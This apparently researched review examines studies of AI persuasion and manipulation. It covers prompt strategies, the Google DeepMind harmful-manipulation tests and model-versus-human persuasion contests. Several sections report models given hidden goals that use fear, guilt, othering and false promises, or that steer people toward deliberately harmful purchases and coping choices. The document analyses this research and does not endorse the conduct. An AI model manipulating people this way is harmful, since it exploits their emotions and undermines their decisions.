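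This matters for emotional appeals because supporters don't need to be convinced. Someone who already thinks child poverty is a disgrace needs only a reason to stop and fill in a form. Sympathy, outrage, the prospect of regret, a plan or a direct request might each provide that reason. An experiment that measures only attitudes would miss this effect, and could rank an emotional strategy below a factual one even if the emotional strategy produced more action.

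### Stories and moral values against information

Most of the evidence that facts persuade better than psychological techniques comes from experiments of that kind. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by an overlapping team, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments with 76,977 UK participants, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts, the most basic of which only told it to be as persuasive as it could.

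| Prompt | What it called for | Effect compared with the basic prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts and a logical case, without emotional appeals | +2.29 |
| All combined | Any mixture of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Many kinds of argument, with rebuttals | +1.26 |
| Social norms | Evidence that similar people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Personal stories with emotional details | −0.02 |
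| Moral reframing | Arguments tied to the person's own values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening first and validating the person's emotions | −1.53 |

Storytelling, the strategy closest to an emotional appeal, did no better or worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse. None of the three backfired. Compared with the control group, a conversation under the basic prompt moved people by about 8.3 points, and the implied effects are roughly 7.6 points for moral reframing and 6.8 for deep canvassing.

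The advantage of information is also modest in absolute terms. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports a boost of "up to 27%", which is the difference between 8.3 and 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. But the advantage appeared in all three experiments. Information beat moral reframing by 1.9 points in the first set of conversations, which used mostly smaller models, and by 4.6 points in the last experiment, which used only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

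None of the eight prompts called simply for an emotional appeal, so the experiments don't support PsyPost's report that information outperformed emotional appeals. The moral reframing prompt told the model to find out which values someone cares about most, such as fairness or loyalty, and to argue in those terms, which it can do without much emotion. The storytelling prompt called for "specific, emotional details", but also for relevant facts woven into the story and a hopeful vision of the future at the end. The information prompt told the model to build a logical case instead of using emotional appeals. The difference in persuasion between these two prompts therefore combines the effects of the story, the emotion, the hopeful ending and differences in the facts supplied.

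The storytelling prompt had another handicap, which was that it told the model to talk about someone it had recently spoken to online, so the model had to invent a person. The consent form had told participants that they might be talking to an AI model, and anyone who suspected this had good reason to doubt the story. A human campaigner describing a neighbour wouldn't face the same suspicion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also note that people may see AI as less empathic, and they caution that their results apply to these strategies only as the models carried them out.

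The researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for the presence of each strategy to check that the models had followed their prompts. The assigned strategy received the highest average score in every group. No human graders confirmed the scores, and the researchers advise against relying on them heavily. Participants rated whether they had enjoyed the conversation, learned a lot, heard strong arguments and felt understood. None of these ratings measured sadness, anger or hope, so we can't tell from the study whether the stories failed to move people or moved them without persuading them.

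Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reached a similar conclusion from election experiments in three countries. Their models persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence and rarely used sophisticated psychological techniques. This finding describes how often the models used these tactics. When models rarely try to arouse emotion, researchers have few chances to see whether it would work.

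### Whether information helps depends on the model

A later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found no overall advantage for information. It compared the information prompt from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, copied word for word, with a plain instruction to persuade. The models argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that US state colleges charge residents. The table gives the increase in the share of people who took the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

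| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *November 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
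| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT, but only the harm to GPT is well established. Each figure in the November experiment is based on about 600 conversations, so chance alone could easily produce a 4-point difference between the two prompts. The gains for Claude and Grok were smaller than that in both experiments. GPT's losses were larger than chance would readily explain, and they occurred with two successive models.

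Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that the benefit of the information prompt varied between models but was always positive. In their last experiment it was largest for GPT-4.5, which moved people by 15.5 points with that prompt and by 10.5 with the others. Surprisingly, the next major GPT model lost half its effect under the same instruction. The choice of issues may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, while the earlier study averaged over hundreds, and a prompt that works well for most issues could easily work poorly for the minimum wage.

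To find out what the models had done differently, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare samples of conversations and propose explanations. They reduced these to ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each. The plain prompt led to more appeals to morals and values and fewer explicit sources and numbers. GPT-5 with the plain prompt, the most persuasive combination, stood out for urging people to take concrete action, such as calling a state representative.

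Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these calls to action. Each additional rating point corresponded to a shift of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, whereas citing sources and numbers had almost no association (0.01). As with the guilt appeals in recorded donation conversations, the cause could run the other way, because a persuader who senses agreement will naturally suggest a next step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that future experiments assign the strategies at random.

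These results weaken the general claim that facts are the best way for a model to persuade, but they don't strengthen the case for emotion. None of the ten strategies is an emotional appeal. The closest are moral appeals and affirming the person's concerns or feelings. A model given a plain prompt can also use any approach, including arguing from facts.

### What an emotional prompt changes besides emotion

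A prompt that gives a model an emotional strategy affects a person's feelings only through several steps. The model has to interpret the instruction, write something that expresses or invites the emotion, and adapt it to the person's replies. The person then has to feel the emotion. Each of these steps can fail, and each can change other things that affect persuasion.

The most obvious difference is the number of facts. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the models made an average of 21.8 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt, 6.9 with the storytelling prompt and 2.1 with moral reframing. The researchers estimate that each additional claim is associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, so the information prompt's 15 extra claims over storytelling would correspond to about 4.5 points. The actual gap between the two was 3.6 points. Having fewer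 facts could therefore explain all of storytelling's disadvantage, and the emotional details might even have helped slightly. This calculation is rough because the 0.3 estimate comes partly from the same two prompts.

Facts about how many children live in poverty, or what happens to sows on intensive farms, may upset people even when the model isn't told to use emotion. Rocklage and colleagues also found that writers tend to use more emotional words when they want to persuade. So a "factual" group in these experiments isn't free of emotion, and comparing it with an emotional group will understate the effect of using emotion rather than none.

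The prompts in the petition experiment also differed in how directly they related to signing. The emotional activation prompt was about creating a state of mind that compels action, and the regret prompt was about the consequences of failing to act. The issue-information prompt was about the importance and urgency of the cause. If the emotional strategies did produce more signatures, this may be because the model spent more of the conversation on the petition and less on the background.

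A model given an emotional prompt may also become warmer, ask more questions or write longer replies, and people who enjoy a conversation may stay in it longer. In the text analysis by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, asking for emotional arguments also produced more appeals to scarcity and to consistency with past commitments, which might persuade people even if they feel no emotion.

### An experiment that could isolate emotion

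To isolate emotion, researchers would have to keep everything else in the message the same. They could give a model a fixed list of facts and a fixed request, and ask it for a neutral and an emotional version of equal length. For the invented flood appeal, the neutral version might open with "The flood displaced 400 families from their homes overnight," and the emotional one with "Imagine losing your home overnight, as 400 families just did." A sentence about a six-year-old who keeps asking when she can go home would be more moving, but it adds a fact, so it would have to appear in both versions or neither. Judges who don't know the experiment's purpose could then check that the two versions differ in emotion and match in clarity, politeness and content.

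A live conversation makes this harder because the model adapts to each person. Someone moved by the first message may write more and so receive more arguments. Researchers could insert the emotional or neutral passage at the same point for everyone and give the model identical instructions for the rest of the conversation. This would also prevent the model from using emotion only after a person resists.

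Experiments need to measure felt emotion before showing the petition or donation page, so that the decision can't affect the answer. Because asking people about their feelings might also affect the decision, only a randomly chosen half of the participants should get these questions. The experiments should measure an action as well as an attitude, and include enough existing supporters and non-supporters to analyse them separately. They also need a control group that has an unrelated conversation, to show whether a strategy backfired or just had a smaller benefit. Empathy, anger and regret each need a separate prompt, because a prompt that combines them, like the one for emotional activation, can hide the effect of one emotion when another fails.

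Even then, the experiment would show only that the emotional wording made the difference. To test whether the feeling itself contributed, researchers could ask a random half of each group to check the passage for mistakes as they read. If this reduced both the feeling and the advantage of the emotional version, the feeling would probably be part of the cause. Some doubt would remain, because checking for mistakes may also change how people think about the facts.

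Such an experiment is feasible. If the true advantage of emotional over neutral wording is about 0.1 standard deviations, as Ng and colleagues' average suggests, researchers would need about 1,400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. The second petition experiment had enough participants for seven groups of that size. Researchers would have to use several models for the conversations, since GPT's response to the information prompt shows that the same instruction can have opposite effects in different models.

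## Experiments that tell a model to manipulate

The models in the petition experiments had instructions to persuade. Two other teams told models to manipulate people, or influence them by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Both teams found that a model with a hidden goal can change many people's choices, but in most of their comparisons, adding manipulative tactics to the model's instructions made no detectable difference.

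### The Google DeepMind experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model.

About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues. Another third talked with a model that had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The rest read cards that favoured one side and didn't talk with a model.

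Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, then had chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US). In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake an extra $1 on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only at the end.

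A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model or cards favoured. It counted as strengthened if someone who was already on that side, or neutral, moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. These thresholds are crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 0 to 49 doesn't. The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

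| Outcome | Goal and manipulative cues | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49%* | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
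| Health: belief flipped | 55%* | 41% | 46% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59%* | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

*\* Significantly higher than with the goal only.*

In the policy studies, the odds of a flipped belief were 2.10 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards (a d of about 0.41). The cards were also meant to persuade, so the gap could be larger if the model were compared with no message at all. But some of the gap may come from having a conversation rather than from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking with the model helped people in the finance studies engage with technical details more than the cards did.

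The model did worst on health. When given only a goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs there than the cards did. This isn't a backfire in the usual sense, because every participant got a persuasive message. Participants in the health studies found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, possibly because its safety training kept it close to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

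In the policy studies, the measured effects on behaviour partly reflect the effects on belief. People saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if the petition also matched the model's goal. A model that changed people's minds could therefore increase the number of counted signatures without making anyone more willing to act.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, they were more likely to take the requested actions, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. But these comparisons pool all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they may show that people in some countries sign and donate more readily regardless of who asks them.

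### How often the model used fear and guilt

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which attributes bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blames it
- raising doubt about the person's environment, such as the news media
- raising doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
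- false urgency or scarcity

On this list, an appeal to fear exaggerates a real danger or invents one. Research on health campaigns uses a broader definition, which also covers accurate warnings, such as one about disease after a flood. The list's definition of guilt is broad enough to include making people feel bad about failing to act, so the line "you have known about them for a week" from the invented flood appeal would probably count.

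In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only a goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues in both groups. If cues fell at random across replies, a five-reply conversation would have an 84% chance of containing at least one when the model had the instructions, and 37% when it had only a goal. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures.

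The researchers also ran conversations with simulated users, where the rates were 64.5% with explicit instructions, 22.3% with the goal alone, and 1.9% when the model only had to help the user reach a decision. The 1.9% rate is the closest to what an ordinary user might encounter, and it fits the audit of everyday advice, in which negative emotional appeals were rare. The other two rates suggest that tests on simulated users can exaggerate how often a model manipulates real people, although the researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read its output.

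A language model judge counted the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Experts who reviewed a small part of that set agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (0.15 on a statistic similar to kappa). Many of the cues behind the 8.8% may therefore be doubtful. The rise to 30.3% is easier to trust, because the same judge scored both groups.

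### Whether using more tactics changed more minds

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, how much people's beliefs and actions change. In the policy studies, explicit instructions to manipulate more than tripled propensity but had no detectable effect on efficacy. The share of beliefs that flipped rose from 46% to 49%, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the extra cues could still have had a modest effect.

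The health and finance results complicate this. The explicit instructions raised the rate of flipped beliefs by 14 points in the health studies, and raised the rate of strengthened beliefs in both subjects. The researchers had checked their automatic judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't count cues in health or finance, where manipulative tactics may well have worked. The instructions also changed more than the tactics. Only the model without these instructions was told to avoid misinformation, and health participants rated the manipulative model as more knowledgeable (3.32 against 2.78 out of 5), so it may have persuaded them by sounding better informed.

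Within the policy conversations, the cues differed in how they related to changes of belief:

| Cue in the conversation | Association with belief change |
|---|---|
| Appeals to fear | Negative |
| Appeals to guilt | Negative |
| Othering and maligning | Positive |
| Doubt about the environment | Positive |

No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating. The negative result for guilt has the same weakness as the one from the recorded donation conversations, because a model may start using guilt or fear when the person is already resisting.

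The topic of the conversation could also produce these patterns. One of the American policies was withdrawing federal money from the public broadcasters NPR and PBS, a topic that invites doubt about the media. If people's views on broadcasting are easier to change than their views on, for example, police use of facial recognition, doubt would appear persuasive even if it had no effect. A simple correlation across conversations can't rule this out.

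Like an anger appeal, othering gives the audience someone to blame. Its positive association is a reason to test anger separately, though nobody measured whether these participants became angry.

### A hidden aim with and without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment in which the model pushed people towards options that were plainly bad for them. They recruited 233 people through the Chinese social network WeChat and the survey platform Prolific, and excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness. Each participant considered either three hypothetical purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop) or three hypothetical emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work).

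Every case had one good option and three harmful ones. For fitness trackers, for instance, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the buyer's budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three assistants for at least ten turns. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores. The neutral assistant was meant to help. The second, a manipulative assistant, earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same scoring plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics with examples.

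| Assistant | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved towards the good option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved towards the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

For both kinds of decision, harmful shifts were about 30 percentage points more common with the assistant that had a hidden aim than with the helpful one. The study had no group without a conversation, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the harm done by the first assistant and how much from the good advice of the second. Some of the harmful shifts were moves from one bad option to another.

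Giving the assistant tactics as well as a hidden aim had no detectable additional effect. The difference between the two manipulative assistants has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the true margin is probably wider because each person made three of the decisions. When the assistant had the tactics, people rated the option it was promoting slightly higher for purchases (7.55 against 7.04 out of 10) and lower for emotional problems (6.61 against 7.19), but neither difference was significant.

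The experiment by Sabour and colleagues supports the claim that someone who wants to manipulate people with GPT-4o doesn't have to supply the tactics. Their conclusion, that manipulation doesn't require sophisticated tactics, is broader than the experiment supports. The assistant without the list of tactics still had instructions to reason about the user's emotions and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy before replying, so it could have come up with flattery and guilt by itself. Sabour and colleagues report which tactics the assistant with the list used, but not which ones the other used, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a model used none.

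The assistant with the list mostly chose pleasant emotions. "Pleasure induction", such as asking users to imagine how happy a product would make them, accounted for 29.8% of its replies about purchases and 45.8% of those about emotional problems. Charm accounted for another 14% to 15%. Guilt trips made up only 2.4% and 5.1%, respectively. These may not be guilt trips in the usual sense, because the list's example is a warning that it would be a shame to miss an offer for the sake of a budget, which sounds more like anticipated regret.

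Most participants called all three assistants helpful. But when asked about purchases, 28.9% of those who used the assistant given specific tactics mentioned signs of influence unprompted, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim and none of those who used the neutral assistant. The difference between the two manipulative assistants could be due to chance, but if it is real, naming the tactics in the instructions made the assistant's influence easier to notice.

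### What the two designs can show about emotion

| | Akbulut and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,101 | 233 |
| Decisions | People's own policy views, imaginary investments, fictional supplements | An imagined user's purchases and emotional problems |
| Stakes | Bonus money that people thought they could lose | None |
| Model's aim | Hidden, on either side of a question | Hidden, always towards harm |
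| Comparison condition | One-sided cards | A helpful assistant |
| Emotional tactics counted | Fear, guilt | Pleasure, charm, guilt |

Akbulut and colleagues provide better evidence of how many people such a model would sway, because their sample was over 40 times as large and participants thought that real money depended on their answers. But supporting high-speed rail or choosing a risky fund isn't necessarily a mistake, so their results measure influence more than harm. Sabour and colleagues measured shifts towards options they had designed to be harmful, but their participants were deciding for an imaginary person, such as someone buying a fitness tracker, and had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

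Both experiments are weak evidence about emotion because neither team assigned an emotional tactic separately from the others or measured what people felt. They show which emotions a model tends to use when it has permission to manipulate, which depends on the setting and the list of tactics it receives. Gemini used fear and guilt in political arguments, while GPT-4o, whose list had no entry for fear, promised happiness to shoppers.

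### Manipulation tests before a model's release

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a safety document published with the model's release, describes an earlier round of the same tests, with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs and behaviour. Both models did better than the cards on most measures.

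Google DeepMind based its decision to release the model mainly on the effects on people. Its threshold is the ability to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so substantially that severe harm would be likely. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro was well below this threshold. It still listed harmful manipulation as a misuse risk when it revised its safety framework in April 2026, according to the newsletter *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

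Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for things such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, whereas Gemini complied more often than before. Refusal rates don't measure whether the arguments would convince anyone, and a company could pass one kind of test while failing the other.

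All these tests cover only text. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google DeepMind plans to add audio, video and images, and is working out how to ethically run tests that involve deeply held personal beliefs. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

### Counting tactics or measuring effects

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation does harm even when it fails. They distinguish process harm, the wrong of undermining someone's ability to decide, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. Suppose the flood charity's chatbot tells someone with no money to spare that refusing will make them responsible for a child's death. The person refuses and feels wretched for the rest of the day. A study that recorded only donations would find no effect, even though the chatbot mistreated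 that person.

Researchers also have practical reasons to count tactics. A developer can search a model's text for tactics before release, while measuring effects takes hundreds of participants for each subject and country. Ethics committees also won't allow experiments that seriously hurt people, so the effects researchers can measure will mostly be mild. An effect too small for an experiment to detect could still matter if a model talks with millions of people.

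The opposing view is that a tactic that changes nothing is at most a minor problem, and that safety work should focus on what happens to people. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, prohibiting manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Counting manipulative cues also gives a false promise about someone's savings the same weight as a mild appeal to guilt. When Gemini was given only a goal, 91% of its replies contained none of the eight cues, yet it flipped nearly as many policy beliefs as the openly manipulative version. A developer could therefore train a model to use none of these cues and still have a persuasive model with a hidden aim.

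Measuring effects alone can't identify manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a mind changed by a sound argument counts the same as one changed by a false alarm. King contrasts facts that help people choose well with emotional exploitation that leads them to choose badly, but an invented danger might get a smoker to quit, and a selection of true facts might sell a terrible investment. Counting tactics would detect the first case, while measuring effects would detect the second.

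Developers therefore have good reason to do both, and to treat a count as evidence of how a model behaves rather than as a forecast of how many people it will sway. Counts must be reliable to serve as that evidence, but the automatic judge and the experts currently barely agree on the difficult cases, where it is also hardest to tell an emotional appeal from an honest warning.

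## Models compared with human persuaders

The manipulation tests compared models with cards or with a helpful assistant, so they don't show whether a model sways more people than a human with the same goal. Studies up to early 2025 found little difference between models and humans on average. In newer contests, models were much more persuasive than skilled humans in typed conversation, but the winning models had instructions to argue from facts. Comparisons of emotional writing show smaller gaps, some of which depend on whether readers know an AI is involved.

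### Rough equality in the early studies

Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and human persuaders was g = 0.02 in the models' favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09), so a large average advantage for either side is unlikely.

The results varied more than sampling error would produce (I² = 76%). A rough calculation from the published interval puts the standard deviation of the true differences at about 0.1, so a model might be 0.2 ahead of humans in one setting and 0.2 behind in another. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the language model, the format or the subject explained this variation. None did alone. Together they accounted for 82% of it, and models did much better against humans in back-and-forth conversation than in single messages. But a regression with five predictors can fit 12 results very closely by chance.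 This one also ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is a good reason to distrust it.

The average is also out of date. Five of the 12 results come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four from GPT-4, and three from Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Hölbling and colleagues observe that the human texts were typically more vivid and emotional, while the models' texts relied more on analysis. They suggest that humans may keep an advantage where persuasion depends on empathy or an authentic story. This is their impression from reading the seven studies. They didn't score each text for emotion or check whether the scores predicted who was more persuasive.

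### Contests with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the human persuaders a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

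| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
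| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1* |

*\* Compared only with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis, the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.*

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

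The format suited the models, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and debaters and canvassers normally rely on speech. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a friend or a family doctor might do much better.

For emotional persuasion, the models' instructions matter more than any of these limits. In all three experiments, the models used the information-led strategy that had worked best in earlier research on political attitudes, while the humans could argue however they liked. The experiments therefore show that a model can beat skilled people without an emotional strategy, but not how well it would do with one.

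### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

The models' replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To measure the effect of speed and length, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested a restricted AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and, on average, as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

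The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasion between humans and models.

In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories or listening when facts weren't working.

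These findings make it unlikely that the models won because they were better at arousing emotion. They are weaker evidence that claims alone made the difference, because shorter replies also have less room for sympathy and vivid description. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points. The number of emotional appeals might have fallen as steeply as the number of claims.

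The coached debaters don't fit the explanation well either. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made about 4.6 afterwards. The restricted AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 points, and each doubling adds the same amount, going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6 points. Either the debaters made up that difference in some other way, perhaps through rapport, emotion or a better choice of arguments, or claims matter less than the correlation suggests.

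Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. An information-led strategy can therefore be manipulative without appealing to emotion, if a model persuades people by making more claims than anyone can check.

### Donations and what people said about their partner

The fourth experiment was about charitable giving, where emotional appeals are common. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. Claude's advantage came more from larger gifts than from additional donors, since the share of people who gave anything was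 only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which amounts to a long efficacy statement. Its success fits the finding that fear and anger appeals are more effective when they include a statement that the recommended action works. But Claude used only this strategy in the experiment, so we can't tell how much the efficacy information contributed.

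Emotion could also have contributed. Participants rated their partner on the seven strategies from the earlier petition trial, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all of them, including emotional activation and anticipated regret. The largest gaps were for if-then plans (15.0 points), escalating commitments (12.6) and information about impact (10.3).

These ratings are weak evidence that Claude aroused more emotion. It had instructions to use only one of the seven strategies, yet its two largest leads were on others. Claude may have used those strategies anyway, or people who felt convinced may have rated their partner highly on everything, a possibility that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to count the tactics in the transcripts, or assign Claude an emotional strategy in some conversations and a factual one in others.

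People who rate a message as warm won't necessarily act on it. In the experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people compared written replies to someone's good or bad news and judged the AI's more compassionate. But according to Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) with two psychologists, people who rated AI-written empathy higher in quality still preferred empathy from a human.

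### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people answered:

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect months later (points) | 95% interval, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
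| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The models' lead shrank to 1.5 points but remained statistically significant. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The effect on donations did not last. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

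As in the petition trial, all these effects depend on getting someone to talk. Suppose one person in a hundred would talk to a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes without pay. An effect of 12.9 points on that person averages 0.13 points across everyone the campaign contacted, so a leaflet that moved every reader by 0.2 points would achieve more. This matters less for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk with one every week without being paid, sometimes about politics.

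### Emotional appeals written by models and by people

In a short written appeal, a model has little room to out-persuade people by making more claims. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared fundraising posts by GPT-4.5 and by human writers for six American cancer charities. The posts could be up to 280 characters long, and both the model and the humans were allowed to use "emotionally engaging language". The human writers in the first experiment were 16 graduate students and postgraduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 laypeople competing for $10 prizes. Each participant read six posts without knowing who had written them, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

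| | Experiment 1 (658 people) | Experiment 2 (642 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per GPT-4.5 post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of the bonus given per human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Rated persuasiveness of GPT-4.5 posts (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.81 |
| Rated persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.46 |

GPT-4.5's advantage in donations was about 0.1 standard deviations in both experiments, or less than a third of a cent per post. Because all six posts competed for the same 10 cents, the experiments show which posts attracted a larger share, but not whether people would give more in total if a charity switched to a model.

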